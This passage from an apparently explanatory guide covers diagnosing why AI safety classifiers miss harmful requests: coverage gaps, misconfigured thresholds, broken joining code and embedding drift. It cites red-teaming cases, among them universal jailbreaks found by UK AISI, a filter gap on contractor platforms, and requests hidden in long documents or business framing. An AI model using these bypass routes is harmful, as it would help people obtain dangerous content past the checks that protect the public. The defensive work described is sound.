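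The signs of a timeout are a missing score and a waiting time equal to the limit. They are easy to miss if the code records "allow" whenever the classifier fails to respond, because the log entry then looks like a real decision. Engineers should give "no verdict" its own value in the log. Timeouts also tend to cluster when the service is busy, so a replay when it is quiet will often block the request. If that happens, the investigator should find out what differed in the original run rather than conclude that the safeguard works.

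Sometimes a safeguard logs a verdict but doesn't act on it. A developer may run a new classifier for a few weeks in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, to count false positives before they affect users. If nobody turns blocking on afterwards, the classifier keeps logging correct verdicts while harmful answers reach users. The log looks the same when blocking is on but a bug discards the verdict, so investigators can check the setting to tell the two apart.

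But some layers aren't meant to block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system called self-assessment, in which Claude judges a conversation right after replying and writes a short note for later review. It has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. A self-assessment flag on a released answer therefore doesn't indicate a fault in that layer. But if self-assessment keeps flagging serious conversations on a route where the blocking classifier has never flagged one, the classifier may not be running there.

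### Comparing counts on each route

A trace follows a single known request. To check whether other requests are getting through the same way, the investigator can compare the number of requests on each route through the product with the number of classifier decisions. The table shows one day of invented traffic for a classifier that should make one decision per request.

| Route | Requests | Classifier decisions | Requests without a decision |
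|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 4,000,000 | 3,999,600 | 0.01% |
| Phone app | 2,500,000 | 2,499,800 | 0.008% |
| Programming interface | 3,000,000 | 2,994,000 | 0.2% |
| Overnight batch jobs | 40,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All routes | 9,540,000 | 9,493,400 | 0.49% |

About 99.5% of requests have a classifier decision, which would worry few people, but the breakdown by route shows two separate problems. The classifier never runs on batch jobs, and an intermittent fault, perhaps a timeout, affects one in 500 API requests.

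The request count has to come from a system that doesn't depend on the classifier. If the classifier's own log supplies both the number of requests and the number of requests checked, any request sent by a route the classifier never runs on is missing from both, and the two counts still match. The servers that run the model are a good source because they produce every answer. Billing records are weaker because a company may not bill its own staff or contractors.

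Repeated decisions can also hide missing ones. If the system retries 5,000 requests and records two decisions for each, the 5,000 extra decisions offset 5,000 other requests that have none. Matching individual identifiers avoids this, though it takes more work than comparing totals.

The expected number of decisions is smaller for layers that read only a sample. Anthropic, for example, monitors its staff's use of its models. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that shows signs of tool use. At 0.2%, a million requests should produce about 2,000 monitor decisions, so a count of 1,000 would be a clear sign of trouble. But a missing decision for a single request is almost no evidence of a fault, because 998 out of 1,000 requests have none.

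Counting decisions takes little effort and can reveal very small gaps, but it can't show that the decisions had any effect. A classifier still adds one to the count if it received only half the text or if the system ignored its verdict. To check the effect, someone has to send a request that the safeguard should block.

### Sending known test requests

A known test request is one that the working safeguard reliably blocks. If it gets an answer on some route, the safeguard may not be running there. One answer isn't proof, because a working classifier that blocks 95% of such requests lets one in twenty through. If three different test requests all get answers on the same route, chance is a poor explanation, since a working classifier with independent errors would let all three through only about once in 8,000 trials. Sending the same text three times would provide much less evidence, because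 the classifier may make the same error each time.

The number of test requests needed to find a gap depends on the kind of gap. If a route is wholly unfiltered, one test request sent down it will get through. If a small share of all traffic bypasses the filter at random, it takes many more, roughly 3 divided by that share for a 95% chance that at least one gets through.

| Share of traffic that bypasses the filter | Random test requests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
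|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if the test requests are spread over the routes in the same proportions as real traffic. Testers usually send everything through the one interface their tools connect to, and 300 requests through the website don't test batch jobs at all. In the invented example, batch jobs make up 0.4% of traffic, so random testing would need about 700 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one batch job. Four test requests, one per route, would find that gap. They would almost certainly miss the 0.2% fault on the programming interface, which is immediately visible in the counts.

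The two searches therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, but both need a complete list of routes, since investigators won't test a route they have forgotten. It is safer to build the list from the model servers' records of where requests come from than from product documentation, which may leave out internal tools and contractors' websites.

### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

Anthropic had a coverage gap of this kind on the human feedback platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not protected these platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap ran from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000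 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

The safeguard failed because the contractors' traffic carried a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. The Next Web writes that the classifiers did not run, but its description of the setting would also fit classifiers that ran while the system discarded their results. That would make the failure a misconfiguration rather than a coverage gap in the strict sense. Either way, the urgent repair is to stop applying the setting to contractors.

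Anthropic deliberately exempts some customers from its classifiers, and vetting is meant to make up for the missing protection. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

Either search would probably have exposed the gap within days. One test request that the biology classifier normally blocks would have received an answer, and the counts would have shown an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day with no flags. An alarm triggered by a sudden drop in flags would not have gone off, because there had never been any flags on these platforms.

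Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February. The Next Web's account doesn't explain how. It mentions an outside tip in April, but that tip concerned a separate incident in which a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, also had no blocking biology classifiers, and the contractors could access it for about two weeks. Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in the February report, so a test of every route listed there would have missed them.

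After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff then read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. None of these was a clear case of worrying misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

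This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. If 30 transcripts chosen at random from the 378 contain no misuse, the full set could still contain about 34 that do, at the usual 95% confidence level. A careful attacker would also want a red-teaming job, because requests for dangerous biology look normal there. According to The Next Web, the report acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

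The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The red-teaming transcripts offer a way to estimate this, because the company knows that many of them contain harmful requests. If Sonnet 5 flagged nearly all the biology exercises, it probably found most similar requests from other contractors too. If it flagged only a third, the figure of 62 is much less informative. The published accounts give the number it flagged but not the number it should have flagged.

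Searches of old records can have coverage gaps too. When Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the internet, its search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed this in August while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found all four known incidents. Checking for known incidents is a sensible minimum test of any such search.

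Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the human feedback gap raised the real-world risk because, like OpenAI, it expects an attacker to need sustained help, and the contractors' conversations were mostly short. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and a person could get sustained help over many short conversations. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone stuck on a single step might need only one useful answer. These objections don't show that misuse happened, but they make short conversations a weak reason to rule it out.

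The gap also led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk as very low in February but now thinks the rating should have been low, and Clubic gives the current one as "low but not negligible". (Anthropic's separate rating for models acting against their developers' wishes also rose, because of the cybersecurity incidents.) The company added that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since the setting had gone unnoticed for so long at a company that was publishing detailed accounts of its safeguards. thezvi concludes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

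### Switching off single layers

A working layer can hide a broken one. If the input classifier blocks a test request, the request never reaches the output classifier, which could be disconnected without anyone noticing. Testers can expose such faults by switching off layers one at a time in a closed test system. The table shows invented results for 200 known harmful requests.

| Layers running | Requests that got a harmful answer, out of 200 |
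|---|---|
| All layers | 4 |
| All except the input classifier | 7 |
| All except the model's refusals | 12 |
| All except the output classifier | 4 |
| Only the output classifier | 200 |

Removing the output classifier makes no difference, which could mean that it isn't working or that the other layers catch everything it would have caught. Testers therefore also run the classifier alone, switching off the model's refusals by using a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would decline. A working classifier would have blocked most of the 200 requests, but this one blocked none, so either it isn't running or its verdicts have no effect.

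OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that the institute could test individual parts of the system. It also supplied helpful-only models, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models produced before giving a verdict. This reasoning can help diagnose a failure by showing whether the error lay in interpreting the request or in applying the policy.

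The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testing started again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular findings. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in how the system enforced its policies, and some to retraining parts of the classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports fell into each group, but the range of fixes shows that classifier weaknesses were only part of the problem, even though the testers had set out to find jailbreaks.

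OpenAI had also turned off account bans during the tests, so the institute's experts could continue after attempts that might have got an ordinary user banned. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. The company infers that its usage monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker doing the same. This is plausible, but the tests didn't measure it, because the layer that was supposed to act on those flags was off. The account is also OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in the conclusion.

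Testing layers separately can miss faults that appear only in combination, so after checking each layer, testers also need to test the whole stack. In a related project that July, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Its team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This was an attack on the product's users, whereas the work with UK AISI concerned misuse by them, but the same lesson applies to testing for misuse.

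UK AISI's findings included configuration vulnerabilities that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration. A skilled team with detailed knowledge of the system had found these vulnerabilities while looking for ways to beat the safeguards, and real attackers can be expected to look for them too. An attacker's skill is therefore weak evidence that the classifier was at fault. Even when the logs show a long and clever campaign, the investigator has to check whether the successful request reached the classifier.

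## Comparing the live safeguard with the version that was tested

A trace may show only that every layer ran and returned an ordinary "allow" verdict for a harmful answer, without revealing the cause. The next step is to check whether the live safeguard matched the one the developer tested. Developers evaluate one combination of models, code and settings before release, and later updates, emergency changes and mistakes can make the live system differ from it.

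### Replaying the request at three points

The investigator replays the logged request on the live system, using the route and account settings from the incident, and on a closed copy set up as the developer configured it for evaluation. The investigator also runs the classifier alone, with its approved settings, on the exact logged text.

A replay needs the exact text that the main model received, including earlier messages and attached files, rather than the classifier's copy. Faulty code may have cut or changed that copy, and replaying it would then repeat the fault. Testing an output classifier also requires the original harmful answer, because the model answers somewhat differently on each run and a new answer may be harmless.

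In the table below, "joining code" means the software that passes text to the classifier and acts on its verdict.

| Live system | Tested version | Classifier alone | Most likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Catches | Catches | Misconfiguration | List every difference between the two systems |
| Misses | Misses | Catches | Defect in the joining code | Check what goes into the classifier and what happens to its verdict |
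| Misses | Misses | Misses | The classifier's judgement | Test the same request in plain words |
| Misses | Catches | Misses | A change in another layer, such as the model's refusals | Compare the models and their instructions |
| Catches | Catches | Catches | An outage, random variation or a later change | Repeat the replay and check the dates of changes |

If the live system misses a request that the tested version catches, the two systems differ in some way. The cause is probably a wrong setting, but it could be a bug in newly released code. The developer may also have made the change on purpose, accepting more misses to reduce false positives. The record of changes should show which it was.

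If the classifier catches the request when run alone but the full safeguard misses it, the code may still be sound. In a two-stage safeguard, the slower second classifier may be able to catch a request that the fast first one never passed to it. In that case the first classifier made an ordinary miss, which the investigator can find by running each stage alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's two-stage monitor caught 94.8% of the biology examples in a deliberately difficult test set, but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. A developer with results like these should expect the safeguard to miss about one in five difficult cybersecurity requests even when it is working as it did in testing.

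The same card describes a replay of one attack under different configurations. OpenAI's automated search had found a universal jailbreak, and the company measured how often an attacker using it could solve tasks from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. The attacker solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with an early version of the safeguards, and 0% after further fixes. Since the attack stayed the same, the changes to the safeguards probably explain the drop.

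### When the live system now blocks the request

A single blocked replay is not very informative. Suppose the model's answers vary, so the live system blocks a certain request only 95% of the time. One replay will probably be blocked even if nobody has changed anything since the incident. Fifty replays are much more informative. If three get through, random variation is enough to explain the incident. If none do, the request probably gets through less than 6% of the time, and an outage or a later change becomes more plausible.

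Comparing two systems also requires repeated runs. If the live system lets through 12 of 20 replays and the tested version lets through 1 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than 1 in 4,000 comparisons. If the live system lets through only 3 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

Some misses look random because servers are running different settings. If 5 of 100 servers still have old settings after an update, they will handle about 5% of requests, and most replays will go to the other 95. The investigator can check for this by grouping misses by server, if the log records which server handled each request.

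If the company has moved the flagged account to stricter blocking since the incident, a replay from that account could be blocked under settings that did not apply to the original request. The investigator should instead use a test account with the settings that the user's account had at the time. To check for later changes to the system itself, engineers can rebuild the version that was live on the day of the incident and run the request on it.

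Replays also introduce errors. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its policies by replaying past conversations with the new model writing the last reply. The company warned that the conditions of real use are hard to reconstruct. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured this error by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with real use. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 8 or 12. This is good enough for forecasting, but the test covered only the model's own replies, without the classifiers, and left out conversations with images.

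An investigator can run a similar check on a smaller scale by replaying 200 requests that the live system reliably blocks. If the replay blocks only 150 of them, it doesn't reproduce the live system well enough to support a diagnosis.

Developers also have to preserve the tested version, including its code, settings and policy text. OpenAI changed its replay software so much between the two releases that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what later happened. The tested version may also have had faults. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests because the original runs were misconfigured.

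### What to compare

If the live system and the tested version give different results, the investigator compares their settings one by one.

| Setting | How a difference can let a harmful request through |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new model may refuse fewer requests or write answers unlike those the classifier trained on |
| Classifier version | An older classifier may lack training on recent attacks |
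| Threshold | A higher threshold allows requests with higher scores |
| Prompt template, the fixed text placed around a request before the classifier reads it | The wrong template can change scores, or lead some classifiers to answer the request instead of labelling it |
| Policy text | An old policy may leave out a kind of harm |
| Category mapping, the rules that turn the classifier's labels into actions | A label that should block a request may lead to no action |
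| Language and file handling | One system may translate text or read attachments while the other doesn't |
| Customer settings | The account may have more permissive rules than it should |

A model's name isn't enough to identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions under the same names. An investigator who chose "GPT-5.6 Sol" for a replay could easily test the wrong version. Exact build numbers or hashes of the model files prevent this mistake.

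Customer settings can greatly change how many requests a model completes. OpenAI offers approved security teams a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. If an account had this access by mistake, the safeguards would seem to have failed for that user, but replaying the same requests from a standard account would almost always end in a block.

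Category mapping is easy to overlook because the setting can look correct but have no effect. *Where did Controversial go?*, an undated web page, describes this problem in Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Three retrained versions never used the "controversial" label because their training data marked text only as safe or unsafe. Customers could still choose how the system should treat controversial text, but their choice no longer had any effect. The version that caught the most harmful text also produced many more false positives, so a better detection rate did not mean the retraining had gone well.

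Comparing configuration files may not be enough, because a server can keep using old values until someone restarts it. Engineers should therefore read the settings from the running system.

### An example with the wrong threshold

Suppose a user of an invented chat assistant receives a harmful answer on May 14. Replays give these results:

| | Score | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | 0.63 | 0.80 | Allow |
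| Tested version | 0.63 | 0.50 | Block |
| Classifier alone | 0.63 | 0.50 | Block |

The live and tested versions gave the request the same score. A different classifier version, template or text would very probably have changed the score, so the threshold is the most likely cause. The investigator confirms this by changing only the threshold in a copy of the live system, from 0.80 to 0.50, after which the copy blocks the request.

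The change record shows that an engineer raised the threshold on May 2, after complaints about false positives, and forgot to restore it. This is a misconfiguration. If the company had approved the higher threshold as a permanent change, the safeguard would have been running as intended, and the company would have to decide whether fewer false positives were worth the extra misses.

The investigator can also use the log to estimate how many harmful requests the live threshold let through. Suppose 2,600 requests since May 2 had scores of at least 0.50 but below 0.80. The investigator reads a random sample of 200 and finds that 30 were harmful, which suggests about 390 harmful requests among the 2,600. The other 2,210 or so were harmless requests that the tested threshold would have blocked, so the complaints were reasonable too.

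Other results would have pointed to other faults. If the live system gave 0.31, which is below both thresholds, while the tested version still gave 0.63, the investigator would look for a difference in the classifier version, the template or the text. If both systems gave 0.31 but the classifier gave 0.63 when run alone, the joining code in both systems probably changed the text. If both systems gave 0.63, used a threshold of 0.50 and still released the answer, the code failed to act on the verdict.

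### Defects in the joining code

A test can show whether a defect in the joining code comes before or after the classifier. In a closed copy of the system, engineers replace the classifier with a stand-in that always returns the verdict that the real classifier gave when it ran alone. If the system still releases the harmful answer, the code that handles verdicts is at fault. If the system blocks the answer, that code works, and the engineers can compare the text that the classifier received with the text that the main model received.

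The stand-in should copy the real output exactly, including the spelling of the label. A program that handles "unsafe" correctly may do nothing with a rarer label such as "unsafe: biology", and a stand-in that returned only "unsafe" would not reveal that fault.

Detailed public accounts of such defects in AI safeguards are hard to find, but similar mistakes are familiar from other software. For example, a classifier might return 0.63 to a program that expects a percentage and blocks only scores above 50. The program would then block nothing, so a single test request that should be blocked would probably expose the defect. Defects that affect fewer requests can last much longer. To save time, the code might reuse a verdict from earlier in a conversation and so miss a harmful message the user has added since. Testers who send only single messages would never see this fault.

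A defect in both systems can also undermine the developer's test results. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests when it runs alone, but the code connecting it to the product doesn't pass it attached files. If one in ten harmful requests has all its harmful text in an attachment, the product will catch only about 85.5%. A developer who had tested the classifier alone would still report 95%.

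### When a model update breaks a classifier

Some classifiers read an embedding, a list of numbers the main model computes to represent a text, rather than the text itself. A developer may train such a classifier on embeddings from one version of the model and leave it unchanged when the model changes. If the new version represents the same text with different numbers, the classifier may no longer work.

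Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed their embeddings with two small Qwen models. They used 7,000 comments to train a simple classifier, 1,000 to choose its settings and 2,000 to test it. The classifier used a weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding to estimate the probability that the comment was toxic. The researchers then altered the test embeddings, mostly by adding random noise, without retraining the classifier.

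They measured the damage with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%. To calculate it, compare every harmful text with every harmless text:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the harmful text scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one harmful and one harmless text}}$$

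For example, suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is about 83%.

In the study, ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50% once the noise setting reached about 0.02. Below 0.01 it fell by less than 5%, so the classifier failed abruptly. Lowering the threshold can't repair a classifier with a ROC-AUC of 50%, because its scores no longer separate harmful texts from harmless ones. The wrong threshold in the May example would leave ROC-AUC unchanged, so a team that monitored only ROC-AUC would miss the error.

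The failure was also hard to see in the classifier's confidence scores. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Testing a classifier on texts with known labels exposes the problem much more clearly. If it normally catches 90% of harmful texts, it should catch about 36 of 40, but it would catch about 20 if it were guessing.

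These results may not closely match the effects of a real model update. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways and that the size of real changes is unknown. They did not compare two successive versions of the same model. Their random noise also differed from text to text, whereas a real update might change the embeddings of similar texts in similar ways and so preserve more of the difference between toxic and harmless texts.

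The reported size of the shifts also conflicts with the paper's printed formula. The abstract describes a noise setting of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1 degree, but the formula adds noise of that typical size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. If the experiment followed the formula, an embedding of length 1 shifted by about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, which turned it by about 31 degrees.

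The researchers also report that ROC-AUC fell to roughly 50% when they moved all the embeddings in the same direction. By their formula, this shift should add almost the same amount to every score and leave the order of the texts nearly unchanged. Either the experiment differed from the formula or something else caused the drop. The study is therefore a reasonable warning about silent failure, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much change a real classifier can tolerate.

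OpenAI's practice of training such classifiers separately for each model is a firmer reason to be careful. The company later gave GPT-6 Sol the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol, but "same" may refer only to their design. If OpenAI followed this practice, GPT-6 Sol needed newly trained versions of these classifiers. An investigator who sees "same safeguards" in a release note still has to check which classifier runs with which model.

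The three-point replay needs a small change for classifiers like these, because they can't score text without a model to compute the numbers they read. The investigator runs the classifier once with the model it was trained on and once with the live model. If it catches the request only with the older model, the model update probably broke it. Classifiers that read text don't have this problem, though they may still be worse at recognising a new model's answers.

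### GPT-5.5 and the configuration nobody could verify

A configuration problem can also prevent anyone from checking whether a repair worked, as happened with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, published on April 23, 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model used tools over several steps.

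OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because of what the card calls "a configuration issue in the version provided". The card doesn't describe the issue or say when it was discovered.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead places the issue in the deployed version. If the public product had the wrong settings, users may have had weaker protection than OpenAI intended, but if only the institute's copy had them, users may have had the repaired safeguards all along. OpenAI's wording is the better guide because the company supplied the tested version and knew what was in it, but that wording doesn't establish that the public product was free of the problem.

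The card also gives a clearer result, from testing campaigns that OpenAI ran with outside experts. OpenAI says its final launch configuration blocked all verified, high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks from those campaigns. This is useful evidence because the company tested known attacks against the configuration it released. But the claim covers only those jailbreaks, and the card describes the institute's work separately. OpenAI may also have tried the institute's jailbreak on the final configuration, but it doesn't report doing so.

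It therefore remained unknown whether the updates stopped the original jailbreak, and whether the institute could have found another in a few more hours. The institute already had the requests that worked. Running them again on the public product and on a corrected copy would have answered the first question and shown whether the configuration issue affected only the test version. Answering the second would require skilled attackers to try again, because a safeguard can block every known version of an attack and still miss a new one.

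AISI's list of blog posts up to October 26, 2026 includes an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity abilities but no later test of the model's safeguards. The institute may have retested them without announcing it.

UK AISI did test the next model, GPT-5.6, and found universal jailbreaks for its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing up to its release in July, often within hours. It found them even though OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The testers had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Even so, the results make it unlikely that GPT-5.5's final configuration would have withstood a determined new attempt by the same team.

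For Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material loss of protection. OpenAI doesn't say whether these included the institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak. If they did, the result shows how well Astra's safeguards resist that jailbreak, but those safeguards differ from the ones GPT-5.5's users had in April.

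## Testing whether the safeguard misses the same request in plain words

If the classifier misses a request even when engineers run it alone with its approved settings, the problem is in the classifier itself. It either doesn't recognise the subject at all or doesn't recognise it in the form the user chose. Form covers everything about a request except what the user wants, including its length, language, file type, wording and framing. A classifier that doesn't recognise the subject needs training examples on it, but if the form is the problem, the classifier needs examples of many subjects in that form. In that case, more examples of the same subject in plain words may do nothing.

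### Three versions of one request

A matched test separates these explanations by running three versions of the request through the classifier: the request as received, the same content stated plainly, and a harmless request in the original form. For example, if a user pasted in a forty-page chemistry report and asked near the end how to make a nerve agent, the plain version would be the question alone, and the harmless version would be the same report with that question replaced by one about making soap.

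| As received | Plain version | Harmless version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Allowed | The classifier doesn't recognise the subject |
| Missed | Caught | Allowed | The form hides the harm |
| Caught | Missed | Blocked | The classifier blocks the form and doesn't recognise the content |
| Caught | Caught | Blocked | The classifier recognises the harm but also blocks the form, which causes false positives |

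In the last two rows, the classifier blocked the harmful request, so neither result would prompt an investigation. These rows matter when a team tests more requests of the same kind, because a classifier that blocks every request in a given form, even harmless ones, can seem to work well on that form.

Most of the work is writing the plain version, which has to ask for the same help in the same detail. The classifier may flag a version because it names a chemical the original only implied, or may rightly allow one that omits the detail that made the request dangerous. A second person who hasn't seen the verdicts should therefore confirm that both versions ask for the same thing. Writing three or four plain versions also helps, because a single wording can pass or fail by luck. For an output classifier, the investigator also has to restate the answer plainly, since the classifier reads that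 too.

Scores are more informative than verdicts here. With a threshold of 0.50, a request that scores 0.49 as received and 0.52 in plain words changes from allowed to blocked, even though the request's form barely affected the score. A change from 0.05 to 0.95 is strong evidence that the form affected how the safeguard scored the request.

### Comparing many pairs

One matched test can explain a single miss, but the investigator needs many pairs to learn whether a form generally defeats the classifier. The sample should include harmful requests in that form that the classifier caught as well as ones it missed. Using only misses would bias the result, because verdicts vary a little with wording. On average, the classifier will catch more of the requests it previously missed after any rewording, even one that is no plainer.

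Take an invented sample of 80 harmful requests inside long documents, each paired with a plain version:

| | Caught in plain words | Missed in plain words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught as received | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Missed as received | 34 | 18 | 52 |
| Total | 58 | 22 | 80 |

The classifier caught 35% of the requests as received and 72.5% in plain words. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 42 pairs in which both versions got the same verdict, because they don't favour either form. If form made no difference, the other 38 pairs should split about evenly, with 19 going each way. Let *b* be the number caught only in plain words and *c* the number caught only as received:

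$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|34-4|-1)^2}{34+4} = \frac{841}{38} \approx 22.1$$

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone gives a result above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a result of 22.1 or more about three times in a million, so the form of the request almost certainly made a difference in this sample.

When few pairs differ, it is better to calculate the probability directly. If six requests were caught only in plain words and one only as received, chance alone would still produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

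The statistic also grows with the number of pairs, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. The table shows that better. Of the 52 requests that the classifier missed as received, it caught 34 in plain words and missed 18 either way. A classifier retrained only on long documents would probably still miss most of those 18, which need training examples on their subjects. The pairs must also be independent. Eighty requests from one user who pasted in the same document each time are closer to one observation than to eighty.

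If the safeguard catches the plain version of a request it missed, the form of the original caused the miss. This does not show that anyone adapted to the safeguard, because people also paste in long documents to save time, write in a second language, or use software that wraps their text in code. If nobody tailored the request to the safeguard, the miss is an ordinary one rather than adaptive evasion. Showing adaptation takes separate evidence that the person chose the form in response to blocks.

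### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Published tests suggest that ordinary misses are common. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten openly available guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers. Young works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, not at any of the companies whose models he tested. He gave each model 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or academic work.

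The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. These figures aren't quite comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that allows nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops when there are fewer of them. The last two columns below estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught, assuming it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

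| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

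LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its estimated detection rate hardly changed. It caught few harmful prompts of either kind. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real and, if anything, slightly larger than reported.

The study can't show whether form or subject caused that drop, because the new prompts differed from the public ones in both. Testing plain versions of the new prompts would have helped separate the two. Some of the new prompts are also questionable tests of a safety classifier. One asks for a refund after the return period has ended, which few developers would expect a guard to block. The new prompts also came from the study itself, so they may over-represent styles that seemed likely to work. The results are good evidence that a high score on public prompts can be a poor predictor of performance on new ones, but weaker evidence about how often guards miss harmful requests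 in real use.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational outputs and checked a sample by hand. Such an output contains no usable verdict, so the code that reads it determines what happens next. If that code treats an unreadable verdict as "allow", the incident has two causes, the guard's failure to classify and the code's default, and retraining the guard fixes only the first.

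The prompt template can also change the results. When Young tried seven templates on Google's ShieldGemma-2B, the model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. All three versions in a matched test should go through the template that the live system uses, or the test may measure the template's effect instead of the request's.

### Harmful requests in long inputs

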